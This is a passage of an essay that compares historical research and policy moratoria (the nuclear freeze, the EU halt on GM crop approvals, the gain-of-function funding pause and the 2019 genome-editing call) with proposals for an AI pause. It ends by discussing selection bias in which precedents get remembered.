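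Support for a nuclear freeze grew quickly, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that had them on the ballot, in what was then the largest single-issue referendum in American history. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, slightly higher than most polls have found for an AI pause.

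The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution that Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) calls vague and nonbinding, and the Senate defeated a similar one. In 1984 President Reagan easily beat a Democrat who had endorsed the freeze. The campaign's allies later had more success by targeting funding, when Congress voted to cut off money for nuclear tests.

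Historians disagree about whether the movement nevertheless changed Reagan's policy. Wittner thinks it did, and his best evidence comes from Reagan's own officials. Reagan's communications director recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defense program. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner that he chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to campaign against the freeze. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

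Wittner also credits the wider peace movement with influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. But he said this in an interview with an American newspaper and had good reason to flatter that audience.

Griffith (2025), in a review of Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that such accounts exaggerate what activists achieved. Reagan wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles on both sides, not freeze them, and he never gave up that goal. He also put hundreds of new missiles into Western Europe, which the movement opposed, and then traded them away in the 1987 treaty. Griffith thinks Reagan signed it partly for military reasons, since it allowed inspections and removed Soviet missiles that threatened Western bases.

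Reagan offered to eliminate the missiles in November 1981, before the freeze campaign's biggest year, so the campaign does not explain the treaty's terms well. European protesters are more likely to have had influence at that stage. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written during the freeze debate, says that antinuclear feeling in Europe had forced the missile talks to begin early. There is good evidence that the American movement changed Reagan's language, because officials recorded their alarm at the time and he changed his tone when the movement was growing fastest. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the conservative activist Terry Dolan complaining that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", though Wittner considers this exaggerated.

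Specialists' sympathies probably explain some of the remaining dispute. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, the commentator Patterson said that most specialists either praise peace activists or complain that they are naive, and put Wittner in the first group. Patterson thought the movement was one of several important influences on nuclear policy. That seems about right for the 1980s, because Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 made possible agreements that American protest could not have produced alone.

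The nuclear freeze movement is an awkward precedent for PauseAI, which wants to turn favorable polls into an organized constituency. The freeze movement had such a constituency in most congressional districts. It frightened the White House and changed what the president said, but it couldn't get him to negotiate the freeze.

### Europe stops approving genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe included environmental groups, Green parties, consumer organizations and some farmers. They did not develop the crops, so they had little to lose from a halt. Until the mid-1990s most Europeans had paid no attention to the subject. In 1996 the first shipments of GM crops arrived, and the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it damaged trust in the officials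 who said food was safe. In Britain, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999, and the big supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own products.

The halt that followed was unofficial. A company needed approval from the European Union (EU) to sell a new GM crop, and the EU stopped giving it. Reuters' *Chronology of EU's ban on gene crops and foods* (2004) reports that the EU had approved 18 GM plant varieties before October 1998, and that for more than five years afterwards it allowed no new ones to be grown. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. A summary by the USTR, the US government's trade office, lists such bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which the European Commission chose not to challenge.

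The dates of the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) organisms are uncertain because no law announced it. The United States dated it from October 1998, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* dates it from June 1999, when several governments said they would block new approvals, to August 2003. The World Trade Organization ruled against the EU in 2006. By then the EU had tightened its labeling rules and resumed deciding on applications, with ten decisions made and more than 30 applications under review, CORDIS reported later that year. Few European farmers grow GM crops even now.

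The protests plausibly caused the halt in GM approvals, but their effect is hard to separate from that of mad cow disease, which made people receptive to the protesters' message. The EU's structure also helped, because a handful of national governments could hold up approvals for the whole bloc. The protests did not start public funding for research on the risks, because the European Commission had been paying for GM safety studies since the 1980s.

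### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that researchers can learn how a pandemic might begin. In July 2014 a group of scientists, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, asked for a halt to the most dangerous of these experiments until someone had assessed the risks objectively. Lipsitch did not do such experiments, so he had less to lose from a halt than Berg did.

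In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cites recent safety incidents at government laboratories. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. These accidents are the likelier reason the government acted that autumn, but neither involved a gain-of-function experiment, so the scientists' call for a moratorium may have influenced which experiments it picked.

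The pause led to funding for an assessment more than for new research. According to HHS, the US health department, it was meant to produce a new policy on funding such work. The analysts who assessed the safety risks could estimate only how risky the experiments were relative to one another, because nobody had collected basic data on how often laboratory accidents happen. They thought fairly simple studies could fill many of the gaps.

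The NIH lifted the pause on gain-of-function research in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review that risky projects must pass before receiving money. In a later update, HHS reported that only three projects had gone through this review, including two that the pause had affected. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the new system, but some said it did not settle how researchers should publish dangerous results. The review also covered only government-funded research.

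### The 2019 call on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that any resulting children can pass the changes on. Scientists called for a partial ban in 2015, but their call didn't stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. *Top Scientists Call for Moratorium Blocking Gene-Edited Babies; Critics Want Action* (Funk, 2019) describes the call that followed in March 2019 as an attempt to prevent more gene-edited babies for now.

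*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, called on countries to commit voluntarily to a temporary ban on using the technique to make children. The 18 signatories included Paul Berg, 45 years after his first moratorium letter, and two pioneers of CRISPR, the main editing tool. They also suggested an international framework for deciding when to allow exceptions, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. The signatories gave up little, because the companies some of them had founded were working on treatments that patients could not pass on to their children.

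No worldwide moratorium followed. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign the call and supported efforts by national science academies to write common standards. A World Health Organization committee was also working on recommendations, but the organization had set it up in December 2018, three months before the call, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*. A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. His experiment is enough to explain both the sentence and the law, without the moratorium call.

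Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, had predicted trouble for the earlier ban, which scientists had modeled on Asilomar. Guttinger argues that the 1974 halt succeeded because of a two-step containment strategy that does not carry over to editing humans. One difference is that a gene-edited child cannot be confined to a laboratory the way a weakened bacterium can.

### What separates the cases, and which conditions hold for AI

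| Case | Could the callers stop the work themselves? | What could an authority withhold? | Commercial interests | Triggering event | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | NIH grants | Small at first | A planned experiment | About 7 months |
| Nuclear freeze | No | Weapons budget | Large | Cold War tension | None |
| GM crops | No | EU approval | Large | Mad cow disease, first imports | About 5 years |
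| Gain-of-function | Mostly not | Federal grants | Small | Laboratory accidents | 3 years |
| Genome editing | Mostly not | Permission under national law | Small | Gene-edited babies | No new global halt |
| AI in 2026 | Partly | Export licenses, chips | Very large | Attack on Hugging Face | Brief company pauses |

Each of the three halts that happened was backed by someone who could withhold money or permission, though the recombinant DNA scientists stopped before the NIH had to use its power. Such power matters only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. Congress could have withheld money for nuclear weapons too, but for most of the 1980s it did not want to.

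Governments have less leverage over AI than the NIH had over biology, because private investors fund frontier models. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 did not restrict training. The EU held up GM crops by leaving applications unanswered, but it can't do the same with general-purpose AI models because companies don't need its approval before releasing them. Control over advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to control over research grants, because training requires those chips.

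Some people calling for restraint in AI, such as Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement, do control the work. In one way they are better placed than Berg, because only a few companies build frontier models, while recombinant DNA work was spreading through laboratories in many countries. But Berg's committee stopped its own experiments first and then asked others to join, which neither Amodei nor the employees did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closer, but the company was responding to incidents, not starting a joint halt. An AI company that stopped would also risk far more than a few months' delay in publishing a discovery.

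Few commercial interests opposed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, whereas many oppose a pause in AI development. The GM case shows that a large industry can still lose, but European shoppers saw little benefit in GM food and could buy something else. By contrast, many of the voters who tell pollsters they want an AI pause use AI themselves.

A triggering event is the only condition that AI clearly meets. The attack on Hugging Face turned a hypothetical danger into a real one, roughly as the laboratory accidents did for gain-of-function research. But such an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium, since the recombinant DNA halt happened without an accident and the gene-edited babies did not lead to a worldwide moratorium.

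The halts in biology were also narrower than the pause proposed in the 2023 AI letter, which had no exact threshold. The halt in Berg's letter covered two kinds of experiment and was to be reviewed at a conference. The US pause covered three kinds of virus and was to last until a policy replaced it. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one looks more like these halts than a general pause does. Another difference is rivalry between great powers. The freeze required Soviet agreement and an AI pause may require China's, whereas Europe and the United States could stop approving crops or funding virus research by themselves.

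### The calls nobody remembers

These five cases are famous, so they cannot show how often calls for a moratorium succeed. Suppose there have been 100 calls and a halt followed 10 of them. If historians write about 80% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, they will cover 8 successes and roughly 5 failures. A reader would conclude that such calls work about 60% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

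Some failed calls for a moratorium get little attention when people look for precedents for an AI pause. In the early 2000s ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials, but companies kept making them. In 2012 more than 100 organizations asked for a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms, with as little effect. The better-known precedents therefore probably overstate how often such calls succeed. It is unclear by how much, because some campaigns are remembered for reasons other than success, as the nuclear freeze is for its size.

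The choice of cases also weakens the comparison of conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can show at most five of them. In only one case could the people calling for a moratorium stop most of the work themselves. Historians could learn how much that mattered by finding other scientists who offered to stop their own work and checking how often their colleagues refused to join them. The cases also influenced one another, since the genome-editing campaigners consciously copied Asilomar and shared a signatory with it.

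A fairer test would list calls for a moratorium regardless of their outcome, such as every one published in *Nature* or *Science* since 1970, and trace what followed each one. It would still miss unannounced halts. Pollack's telephone call stopped Berg's experiment in 1971 without a letter, a conference or a vote, and historians know about it only because of a later public dispute.
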